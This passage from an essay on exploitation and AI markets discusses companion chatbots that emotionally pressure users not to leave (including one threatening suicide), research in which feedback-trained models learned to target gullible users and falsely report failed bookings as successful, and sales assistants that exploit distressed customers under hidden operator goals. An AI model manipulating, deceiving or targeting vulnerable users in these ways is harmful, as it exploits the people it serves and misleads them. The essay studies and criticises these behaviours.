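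In the first experiment, 671 American students learned that they could earn money by eating whole insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Each student was randomly offered $3 or $30. Before deciding, most could watch one of two videos, either about why they might want to eat insects or about why they might not. Afterwards, they had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and reveal the lowest sum for which they would eat them. A student who had agreed to do it for $30 and now wanted at least $45 had made a $15 mistake.

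The larger offer raised the share of students who chose the encouraging video from 81% to 89%, but it didn't lead to more mistakes. About a fifth of choices at $3 turned out badly, compared with just under a tenth at $30. Under a different method of estimating what the students would have wanted, the higher payment increased both the losses and the gains. Even then, Ambuehl found no way of weighing losses against gains that would justify allowing the $3 offer and banning the $30 one.

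In the second experiment, 58 students in Germany decided whether to accept between €20 and €80 to take a 50% chance of losing €100. They could first consult either a "Bold Advisor", who tended to recommend the gamble, or a "Cautious Advisor", who tended to advise against it. When the payment was €70 or more, 47% chose the Bold Advisor, compared with 30% when it was €30 or less. The students also became too hopeful, as their average estimate of the chance of avoiding the loss rose to about 57% when it should have stayed at 50%. But they made only slightly more mistakes, and the results again did not support capping payments. The conclusion held among another 348 people in versions with lower stakes, which included delayed losses and different levels of risk.

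Ambuehl's explanation for why people prefer encouraging information doesn't assume that they are irrational. When the reward is $3, the main danger is agreeing to something horrible for very little. When it is $30, turning down the money becomes a more serious mistake, so it makes sense to look harder for reasons to accept.

The participants were students making small, unfamiliar choices in a laboratory, and Ambuehl recommends similar tests in real markets. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a discount's generosity alone spoils consent. They have little bearing on the student with the countdown clock, because Ambuehl changed how much money people could get and didn't hurry them or play on their feelings.

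### Saying goodbye to a companion

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer ones. A provider that earns more when people stay longer can therefore use a goodbye as a warning that the user is about to leave.

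The researchers tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies played on emotions to keep the user from leaving, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

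The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Part of Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds |
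| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |

A sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and some replies combined tactics.

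People stayed because the promise of "one more thing" made them curious or because other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they expected to enjoy themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people were polite about it. One promised to come back after eight that evening, although the chatbot, Jessie, had just described grabbing them by the arm.

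One weakness of the experiment is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have been happy to go on chatting. But those who got an ordinary farewell left after about 16 seconds, so most were probably ready to go. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, which suggests it doesn't require much of a bond.

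Competition between apps may do little to get rid of the tactic that kept people longest, the fear of missing out. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of the replies and asked whether they would stop using an app that sent it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer was 74 for restraint, 70 for emotional neglect and 46 for a neutral farewell. For the fear of missing out it was 43, so people were no more inclined to leave an app that used this tactic than one that simply said goodbye.

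Later studies have found similar pressure in other parts of these apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five widely used companion apps and found designs in all of them that steer users towards spending more money or time. In HiWaifu, closing a chat brings up an invitation to talk to similar characters. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it includes long relationships, which the experiments with Jessie do not.

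### Whether pleading invalidates consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists making someone feel guilty among the tactics a person might use if he is unwilling to use force or coercion. Mandava and Millum's *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (2013) explains how such tactics can be wrong and still leave consent valid. Suppose a Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She doesn't want to support the movement, but with the flower in her hand she feels bad about walking on, so she pays. He has disrespected her autonomy by making her act on a desire she would reject on reflection. But she knows what she is doing and could easily say no, so Mandava and Millum think her consent is valid. Deception is different, because someone who is wrong about the relevant facts doesn't know what she is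 agreeing to.

Most of the farewells in the table resemble the flower. The user knows she is talking to software and can close it whenever she likes. "I want to say one more thing" is closer to deception if there is nothing in particular to say. "I need you" deceives a user who believes it, assuming the system has no such need.

The suicide threat is more serious. A user who believes that her companion will die if she ends the conversation may feel that she has no choice, even if an outsider thinks she would lose only a chat. Feinberg thinks that if only the victim's own interests are at stake, we should judge the pressure by the victim's fears and not by what would frighten a reasonable person. His example is a man with a pathological terror of being patted on the back, who signs away most of his property to avoid a pat. By that standard, the threat could coerce this user even though another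 user would not take it seriously.

If Mandava and Millum are right about the milder cases, a user can validly agree to stay and still have a complaint. Ferguson could accept this and say that the provider wrongs the user by manipulating her, not by exploiting her. But the provider manipulates her to profit from her guilt or curiosity, which is close to what many people mean by exploitation.

### Whether the user still gains

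De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed, but not whether they were glad afterwards. The most effective reply kept people only about 82 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell did. Repeated every night for a year, that would add up to a little over eight hours, though users might well learn to ignore the reply.

We also have to separate the extra minutes from the service as a whole. Chen and Hiniker cite research in which companions reduced loneliness, but also a randomised trial in which some groups of users ended up with less time and energy for other people. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which longer use increases emotional reliance, which leads to longer use. So companions probably leave some users much better off and others worse off.

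The woman in the earlier example pays $8 a month for an evening companion that is worth $20 to her. Suppose it now pleads with her to stay every night, and she would pay $5 a month to make it stop. The pleading reduces her gain from $12 to $7. She is still better off than with no companion, so a provider could truthfully say that she benefits. But she is $5 worse off than she would be if the same companion let her leave without pleading, and Flourish shows that a provider can build a companion that does.

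If she has a right to leave without the provider playing on her feelings, the civil goodbye is part of her moral baseline. Her position is then like that of the woman with the migraine records, except that she gives up sleep for something the provider already owes her. If the lost sleep costs her $15 a month instead of $5, she would be better off without the companion, so the exchange no longer benefits both sides.

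## Whether an exploiter must know what it is doing

An AI companion may beg people to stay even though its provider never decided that it should. Training it to keep users talking could have produced the begging by itself, and the provider's staff might not know that it happens. The users would lose as much sleep as if the provider had intended it. Before we can say that someone exploits them, we need to settle who the exploiter is and whether the exploiter has to be aware of the wrong.

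### The system acts and the company gains

An exploiter gains something from the person exploited. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who insults medical students abuses them but gains nothing by it, whereas a hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay may well be exploiting them. By this standard the companion itself probably isn't an exploiter, because the provider gets the money. The training process gives the system a numerical reward when users stay, but that number only determines how the process adjusts the software. Unless the system has a welfare of its own, a higher number doesn't make it better off.

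A human employee can be in a similar position. Suppose a salesman on a fixed salary talks a grieving widow into paying too much for a coffin, and his firm keeps the whole profit. We would probably say that the firm exploits her through him, and we would blame him too, because he knew what he was doing. When software does the selling, there may be nobody who knows this. The provider gains without knowing how, and it is doubtful that the system knows anything in the sense that matters for blame. If anyone exploits the users, it must be the provider, which will say in its defence that it did not know what was happening.

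### Ferguson's awareness condition

In *Are we all exploiters?*, Ferguson (2020) argues for a view on which this defence has some force. In one of his examples, he imagines paying a $5 return fare for his bus ride to work. The ride's value to him changes with the weather and with whether he has a class to teach, but the fare stays the same. If a fair price divides the gains in some fixed way, the fare must be unfair on most days, sometimes to him and sometimes to the bus company. Standards based on past injustice have a similar result, because most property has passed through some wrongful transfer.

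If every unfair exchange were exploitation, nearly everyone would exploit someone or be exploited every day, and there would be little point in singling out sweatshops. Ferguson accepts that a wrong can be widespread. Peter Singer argues that the wealthy do far too little for the poor, and his argument is no weaker for implying that so many people act wrongly. But we know roughly who the wealthy are. On the bus, nobody can tell which side has gained too much, so blaming either would be inappropriate, and calling someone an exploiter normally means blaming them.

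Ferguson therefore adds a second condition. On his account, A exploits B if and only if A gains unfairly from B, and A either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do.

He arrives at this wording by rejecting stricter ones. Requiring an intention to gain unfairly would excuse a company that opens a shop in a region for strategic reasons, foreseeing that it will be able to underpay the staff there. Requiring knowledge would excuse a man who sells an apple for $151 on a Tuesday because he thinks only odd-numbered prices are unfair on Tuesdays. He correctly believes he is overcharging, but his reason is too poor for this to count as knowledge. Even requiring a belief that the terms are unfair is too strict, since someone who thinks exploitation is purely about domination might believe he is wronging his victim without thinking the terms are unfair.

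Ferguson's discussion of culpable unawareness covers slave owners who believed in a natural hierarchy of races and should have known better. An anonymous referee asked about an owner who has doubts and studies the question, but finds only propaganda that confirms his view. Ferguson accepts that if his ignorance is really innocent, he doesn't exploit the people he enslaves, although he still wrongs them. This is hard to accept because it makes whether they are exploited depend on what he happened to read. Ferguson softens it by treating the unfair gain as a wrong in itself, whatever the gainer knew, and treating disregard for a reason to take less, whether knowing or negligent, as a second wrong.

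The bus company has a good excuse, because it can't tell how much each ride is worth to each passenger. A provider whose assistant reads users' messages has much better evidence about which users are gaining too little.

### Steiner on unintended exploitation

Steiner (2017), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that if exploitation is a form of injustice, people can exploit others without intending to. This fits his view that exploitation depends on an earlier injustice, since whether one occurred does not depend on what either party is thinking. Other injustices can also be unintentional. If someone buys a stolen bicycle in good faith, the original owner has still lost something that is rightfully hers, even though the buyer did nothing blameworthy.

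Ferguson agrees that exploitation need not be intentional. The two accounts differ on whether people who neither know nor ought to know that they are wronging anyone can be exploiters.

Suppose a provider sells an assistant for job seekers, with a basic plan at $10 a month and a premium plan at $50, and trains it to bring in revenue. Without anyone at the company planning it, the assistant learns to sell the premium plan to people who have just lost their jobs and sound frightened, by repeatedly mentioning how long a search can take, and to recommend the basic plan to more confident users, who would otherwise leave. For one frightened man, the basic plan is worth $55 a month and the premium plan $60. He buys the premium plan and ends up $10 a month better off, but the basic plan would have left him $45 a month better off.

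Let us assume that the provider's extra income from him is unfair by whatever standard is correct, and that he would have resisted the pressure if he hadn't lost his job. The verdicts then depend on the facts as follows.

| How he lost his job | What the provider knew | Ferguson's account | Steiner's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful redundancy | It had no way of knowing about the pressure | No exploitation | No exploitation |
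| Lawful redundancy | It knew, and thought the gain wronged him | Exploitation | No exploitation |
| Unlawful dismissal | It had no way of knowing about the pressure | No exploitation | Exploitation |
| Unlawful dismissal | It knew, and thought the gain wronged him | Exploitation | Exploitation |

The second row is awkward for Steiner. He could avoid the difficulty by holding that the pressure violates the man's rights, so that the sale itself follows an injustice. But then the provider exploits the man in every row, even where it couldn't have known.

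The third row matters less to the man than it seems to, because Ferguson could support refunding him without calling the provider an exploiter. Ferguson thinks an unfair gain is wrong even when the gainer is blameless. Steiner's view is more useful for deciding who has lost out through injustice. But people who accuse an AI company of exploitation usually mean to blame it, and Ferguson's view is more useful for that, so they need something like Ferguson's second condition.

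### Training that finds the vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how a system can learn to single out vulnerable users without anyone telling it to. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

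In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. In another, they asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. When all the users gave good ratings to encouragement and comforting lies, the model learned within a few rounds to urge people to act on those temptations and to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

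The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only a minority, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for endorsing harmful plans. Even when this minority was just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave the rest proper advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would fade with still smaller minorities.

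The experiment involved no real users, and real people's ratings may not reward bad advice as reliably. The result also wasn't mutually beneficial, since someone whom a chatbot encourages to take drugs is probably worse off. The experiment supports the job seeker's case only if training on revenue would teach a model to pick out frightened customers in the same way. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports misaligned behaviour in language models that compete for audiences, which is closer to competing for sales.

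Williams and colleagues also had a model, trained with users of whom 10% were gullible, write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's own good, often while planning to manipulate the user. Openly harmful motives were rare. Taken at face value, this reasoning means the model would not meet Ferguson's belief condition, because it would believe it was helping. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about its intentions. We might call a person who talked himself into such excuses culpably unaware, but it would be odd to say this of a model whose excuses came from training that somebody else gave it.

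*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a business gives a finished model something to sell. It distinguishes the *developer*, which trains the model, from the *operator*, which deploys it to serve customers. The provider in our examples is both, but an airline that uses another company's model is only an operator.

The researchers tested 15 models on 540 everyday choices between two options. They recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other. One airline customer, who says money is extremely tight, asks whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline wanted to promote the voucher, the model recommended it, "considering how tight things are right now".

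Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do it. To check that the models were responding to weakness, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Across the nine open-source models, the operator's goal increased how often the models used a customer's situation as leverage. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when the customer was short of money than when money was no issue, and 6.7 points larger when the customer was anxious than when the customer was calm. When the operator also offered the models points for each success and told them to consider the customer's wants and fears, these differences rose to 15.8 and 11.6 points.

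The basic instruction named only the option to promote, without mentioning distress or poverty. An airline that wrote it would intend to hand out more vouchers, and might never think about which customers accept them. Ferguson's shop owner at least foresees that he will underpay his staff. Whether the airline is less to blame depends on whether it should have foreseen how the assistant would sell. We can't tell from the study how many customers would follow such advice, because its customers were invented and each sent a single message.

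### What provider negligence would mean

A provider is negligent in the relevant sense if it doesn't realise that its gains wrong users but would have realised it with reasonable care. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how a company can miss a warning. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

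According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company released the update. It began withdrawing the update within days and later said the launch had been the wrong decision.

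This is a clearer case of carelessness than of exploitation, because it is hard to see what unfair gain OpenAI made in a few days. But it shows that warning signs can be spread across a company. Some testers had doubts and researchers elsewhere were studying emotional reliance, while the people deciding on the launch had encouraging trial results. A company in this position may never believe that it is wronging anyone. That shouldn't excuse it if it could have found out by asking a few of its own employees.

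Reasonable care also depends on what others have already discovered. Williams and colleagues published their results about six months before the update. A provider that now trains a system on approval or revenue can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. It also can't rely on standard public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse on them than the original. The provider of the job-search assistant would need to compare what the assistant tells frightened people with what it tells confident people who have the same needs. Ferguson thinks a company that avoids this comparison so that it can plead ignorance would usually be culpable for that reason.

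Failing to fix the problem isn't always negligent. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead. A provider could try both methods in good faith and still end up with a system that exploits a few of its users. A provider that discovers this and keeps the system running for the revenue can no longer claim not to know.

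A developer whose model targets vulnerable customers will also find it hard to argue that the behaviour is unavoidable, because safer models exist. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol showed no significant tendency to target these customers, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the operator's option.

When the developer and the operator are different companies, each knows something the other doesn't: the developer can test how its model behaves with any sales goal, and the operator knows what it told the assistant to sell and who its customers are. An outsider who sees only the conversation may be unable to tell which of them is at fault. Jiang and colleagues trained software that distinguished pressure based on a customer's situation from other sales talk with 83% accuracy. But when the operator had told the assistant to hide its goal, software trained on open goals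 did only slightly better than chance at detecting whether there was one. Two people who tried the same task got 56% and 66% right. Including hidden goals in the training examples helped a great deal. The researchers suggest that platforms could also make operators register their commercial goals, so that an investigator could look them up.

### Project Deal

Users can also lose out when AI systems bargain for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this among the company's own staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco each received $100 to spend in a week-long market for their belongings. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without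 consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference or which version would count. They learned only after a survey that the version that counted was one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then handed over the goods.

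The comparison between the models favoured Opus on most measures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per participant | About 2 more with Opus |
| Chance of selling a listed item | About 7 percentage points higher with Opus, not statistically significant |
| Price of the same item in the two mixed markets | $3.64 higher when Opus sold it (44 items) |
| Effect of an Opus seller on price, all four markets | $2.68 higher |
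| Effect of an Opus buyer on price, all four markets | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating of deals | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

These differences are large for a market with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices.

The fairness scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. The ratings are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, though complaints in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, this is compatible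 with no preference or a fairly strong one. Some may also have cared more about what they got than about paying a few extra dollars.

The participants were volunteers from a company that sells these models. They traded small items with colleagues, and only 52 finished the survey. A market with strangers or companies could be much less friendly. The price estimates are also based on deals the agents chose to make, so part of the advantage may come from finding better opportunities.

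In Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices exchanged books through agents. Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The agents traded well but often lacked information about what their users liked. *Project Deal* cites a similar finding about model size from *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which AI buyers and sellers haggled over real consumer products.

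A strong agent doesn't always gain at other people's expense. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with each colour worth different amounts to different players. When some players let an AI agent trade for them, players acting without its help ended up with 21.6% more surplus, because the agent proposed better trades. Players in this game could gain by finding exchanges that suited both sides, whereas two people who have settled on a particular bicycle and are negotiating only its price can gain only at each other's expense.

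### Who exploited the people with weaker agents

Nobody in Project Deal lost money by having Haiku as their agent, since only deals from an all-Opus market went ahead. But suppose the deals from a mixed market had gone ahead instead, and a man with a Haiku agent had paid $2.45 more for a lamp than he would have with Opus. He would still have gained from the deal, because he wanted the lamp at that price.

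The colleague who sold it to him kept the extra money, but she didn't know which models were bargaining and had no reason to suspect a problem. On Ferguson's account she didn't exploit him, even if her gain was unfair. On Steiner's account exploitation requires an earlier injustice, and assigning the models by lot doesn't seem to be one. Anthropic knew that some agents were weaker, but it kept none of the difference in price. The colleague's agent did the bargaining and gained nothing. It is hard to call any of them an exploiter, because none of them both knew about the weaker agents and gained from the sale.

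A commercial provider could know that its free agent costs users money and also profit from that. Suppose it offers a free shopping agent and a stronger one for $20 a month. A man uses the free agent to buy ten second-hand items a month from people with stronger agents. He pays $2.45 more for each item than he would have with the stronger agent, or $24.50 more a month. If the provider has measured this gap, it knows that the free agent costs him money, and it profits because the gap gives people a reason to upgrade.

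The provider could answer that people who hire cheaper lawyers also tend to get worse results, and we don't usually accuse expensive law firms of exploiting them. That is a fair point if the man knows what he is getting, but it is weaker if the provider tells him that the free agent will find him the best price, or says nothing when it can see that he keeps losing.

The lawyer comparison also leaves out what happens if everyone upgrades. By Anthropic's estimates, an Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents, yet in our example each would pay $20 a month. Both might still benefit, since Opus agents completed more deals, but much of the fee would pay for protection against other customers of the same provider.

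In some markets, a weak agent can accept a deal that loses money, which is worse than overpaying. In a simulated supply chain, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that one side accepted a loss in 22.4% of agreed deals with the weakest group of models, 0.6% with mid-level models, and none with the most advanced. Someone whose agent accepts such a deal would have been better off with no deal, so her complaint is that the agent harmed her.

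*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic standard that everyone's agent would meet, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability would stop strong agents from taking advantage of weak ones, but it could prevent people with weak agents from buying from sellers they would have been glad to use, even at a slightly worse price.

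## Prices set for each buyer

A seller doesn't need a clever bargaining agent to get a high price from a buyer who can't go without the product. The captain in Locke's example might be glad to pay £5,000 for a £100 anchor, because without one he expects to lose his ship and crew.

Locke objects to that price. On the reading in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013), he thinks a seller at sea has to work out what his spare anchor is worth to him, given the weather and the rest of his voyage, and then charge what he would charge a captain who wasn't in trouble. If he would part with it for £300, then £300 is just. The price in the nearest port is irrelevant, even though Locke's objection makes the just price sound like the market price.

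Guzmán and Munger find two rules in Locke's examples. One forbids extortion, so a seller may not profit from a buyer's desperation. The other forbids discrimination, so a fair merchant "sells no dearer to Thomas" than to Richard. The anchor seller who demands £5,000 breaks both rules. *Personalised pricing*, in which a company uses data about a buyer to set that buyer's price, can break the second rule even when nobody is desperate.

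Locke's rules have problems. Guzmán and Munger point out that a seller who may charge only what the thing is worth to him must give the buyer the whole surplus, which would outlaw ordinary haggling. They propose instead that the highest just price falls as the buyer becomes more desperate. Mack (2024), in *John Locke on Just Price*, finds many of Locke's verdicts implausible or inconsistent with one another. The two rules are still worth distinguishing, because people who object to personalised prices may have either one in mind.

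### Three buyers

Suppose a provider sells AI checks of tax returns. An architect would pay up to $30 for one, a nurse $20 and a student $10, and each check costs the provider $4. If the provider has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $20. It then sells to the architect and the nurse and makes a profit of $32. At $30 it would sell only to the architect and make $26, and at $10 it would sell to all three but make only $18.

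Now suppose the provider can tell from people's data what each of them would pay, and quotes them $29, $19 and $9.

| | Architect's gain | Nurse's gain | Student's gain | Buyers' total gain | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $20 | $10 | $0 | No sale | $10 | $32 |
| Prices of $29, $19 and $9 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $3 | $45 |

The total surplus rises from $42 to $48, because the student now gets a check that is worth more to him than it costs to supply. The provider gains all of that $6, plus another $7 from the buyers as a group. But only the architect is worse off than at the single price, while the nurse and the student are each $1 better off.

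To compare what the accounts imply, suppose also that the provider spent $30 building the service. If it charged everyone the same price, the lowest price that covered all its costs would be $19, and two of the three buyers would pay it. Suppose for now that all three know how the provider sets its prices.

| Account | Architect, $29 | Nurse, $19 | Student, $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid consent (Ferguson) | No complaint | No complaint | No complaint |
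| Equal shares | $12 too much | $7 too much | $2 too much |
| Price that covers all costs | $10 too much | Fair | $10 too little |
| Locke's rule against discrimination | Complaint | Complaint | No complaint |
| Basic needs | No complaint | No complaint | Complaint only if he goes without necessities |
| Prior injustice (Steiner) | Complaint only if an injustice raised her price | Same | Same |
| Domination (Vrousalis) | Probably no complaint | Probably no complaint | Probably no complaint |

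The equal-shares standard itself requires a different price for each buyer. The fair prices would be $17, $12 and $7. Someone who accepts this standard can object that the provider's three prices are too high, but not that they differ between buyers.

The student is the best evidence that a provider can take nearly all the surplus without wronging the buyer. The provider keeps $5 of the $6 that his purchase creates, but it is hard to see him as a victim. He pays only $5 towards a service that cost $30 to build, while the architect pays $25, and without a personalised price the student would have had nothing.

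The architect has a better case, but we need to know whether she objects to the price or to the difference in prices. We can separate the two by imagining that the provider has three customers, all just like her, and charges each $29. It takes the same share of the surplus as before but discriminates against nobody. If the service cost $75 to build, $29 only just covers the provider's costs, and she seems to have no complaint. If the service cost $30 to build, the provider could have broken even at $14, and she might well say that it overcharges all three.

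She might also object that she has lost something the single price gave her. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) quotes George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says consumers used to have the advantage of being essentially anonymous when a seller set its price. At $20, the architect gained $10 because the provider couldn't tell her from the nurse. She was lucky, but it isn't obvious that she had a right to that gain, since $20 was just the price that made the provider the most money.

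Unlike Ferguson's bus company, the provider sets a price for each buyer, so it has to estimate what the check is worth to the architect before it can quote her $29. If leaving her with a gain of $1 wrongs her, the provider can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know how little she would gain.

The domination verdicts could change depending on why she would pay $30. As described, she just wants a correct tax return. But if she would pay that much because she is terrified of the tax office, and the provider has learned this from her messages, the provider meets Wood's condition of treating a weakness as an opportunity.

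### How much the seller knows

Sellers with better data about buyers don't always profit at the buyers' expense. The economists Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris proved in 2015 that such data can lead a monopolist to any division of the surplus that meets three conditions: buyers don't lose by buying, the seller makes at least as much as it would with its best single price, and the two sides together gain no more than trade could create.

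Data can also help buyers. Suppose the provider has 300 customers, 100 like each of the original three. It doesn't know what any individual would pay, but it can tell who belongs to a university. University members include all 100 of the people who would pay $10, plus 20 who would pay $20 and 30 who would pay $30. The provider's best price for this group is $10, which makes $900 after the cost of the checks. At $20 it would lose the 100 who would pay only $10 and make $800. Its best price for everyone else is still $20.

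| What the provider knows | Prices | Buyers' total gain | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $20 | $1,000 | $3,200 |
| Who belongs to a university | $10 or $20 | $1,500 | $3,300 |
| What each person would pay | $29, $19 or $9 | $300 | $4,500 |

The university discount raises both profit and the buyers' total gain, and nobody pays more than before. Buyers benefit because the provider's information is crude. To win the customers who would pay only $10, it must also offer that price to 50 people who would have paid more. If it could identify those 50, it would stop giving them the discount. With other kinds of data, the buyers' total gain could be as high as $1,600 or as low as nothing, and the provider wouldn't necessarily gain what the buyers lost.

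The best-known field test of personalised pricing produced a similar mix of winners and losers. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that was charging many of its business customers $99 a month. They first quoted new customers random prices to see who would sign up. They then used machine learning and customers' registration details to predict how each customer would respond to a price, and tested the resulting personalised prices on a new group.

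The first experiment showed that ZipRecruiter had been charging far less than it could. The most profitable single price would have raised its profit by 55%, and personalised prices added another 19% to that. Personalisation reduced customers' total surplus, by 23% according to an early version of the paper, but more than 60% of customers got a lower price than the most profitable single one. As with the architect and the nurse, a minority paid enough extra to outweigh what the majority saved. In simulations, Dubé and Misra found that giving the seller more detailed data sometimes raised customers' total gain and sometimes lowered it.

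These customers were businesses, so the results are limited evidence about the effect on poor households. Most customers did better with personalised prices than with the most profitable single price, but that price was well above the $99 they had been paying. If ZipRecruiter would otherwise have kept charging $99, personalised pricing looks much worse for them.

Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, allows that charging everyone the most they would pay could improve equality of both welfare and resources. The effect depends on why some people would pay more. Greater equality is plausible if they are rich, but much less plausible for a ride to hospital, where someone will pay more because he is in pain.

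### Prices that follow mistakes

So far each buyer has known what the tax check is worth. The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill points out that what people will pay depends on what they believe about a product, and those beliefs may be wrong. People may overestimate how often they will use it, for example, or underestimate its total cost. An algorithm that predicts what they will pay picks up these mistakes along with their real preferences.

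Suppose the student's tax affairs are so simple that a check would save him only $3, though he thinks it is worth $10. At the single price of $20, he doesn't buy, so his mistake does him no harm. At a personalised price of $9, he buys the check and loses $6, while the provider makes $5. The extra sale was the main argument for personalised prices in the original example, but here it leaves the two of them $1 worse off together, because the provider spends $4 to supply a check worth $3.

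The architect can lose in the same way. If the check is really worth $24 to her instead of $30, she gains $4 at the single price and loses $5 at $29. Neither she nor the student is then a victim of mutually beneficial exploitation, because both would have been better off with no deal. But if her mistake is smaller and the check is worth $29.50, she gains 50 cents, and the provider has still charged her for a benefit she only imagined.

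Some mistakes make personalised prices better for the buyer. If the check would save the nurse $40 and she thinks it is worth only $20, she gets it for $19 and gains $21. However, the provider has a reason to correct her mistake but not the student's. Its assistant could give her true and useful information about deductions she has overlooked, and then quote her $39. Bar-Gill also worries that sellers will encourage people to overvalue what they are buying, which would raise the price they are willing to pay.

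This weakens Ferguson's defence of the provider more than the size of its profit does. He can say that the architect waives any complaint about an unfair price if she understands the deal. That is harder to say of someone who pays $29 because she is wrong about what she is getting, particularly if the provider knows it.

### Secret prices

The philosopher Jeffrey Moriarty thinks personalised pricing can be acceptable if sellers disclose it. Charging different people different prices is an old and mostly uncontroversial practice. But he thinks an online retailer that personalises its prices without telling anyone competes unfairly for the surplus, and should either disclose the practice or stop.

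The objection makes sense if we compare a web page with a market stall. People who haggle know that the seller wants to find the most they will pay, so they can hide their enthusiasm or walk away. Someone who sees "$29" on a web page usually assumes that everyone gets that price. The architect doesn't know that she is bargaining, and the other side has already estimated the most she will pay.

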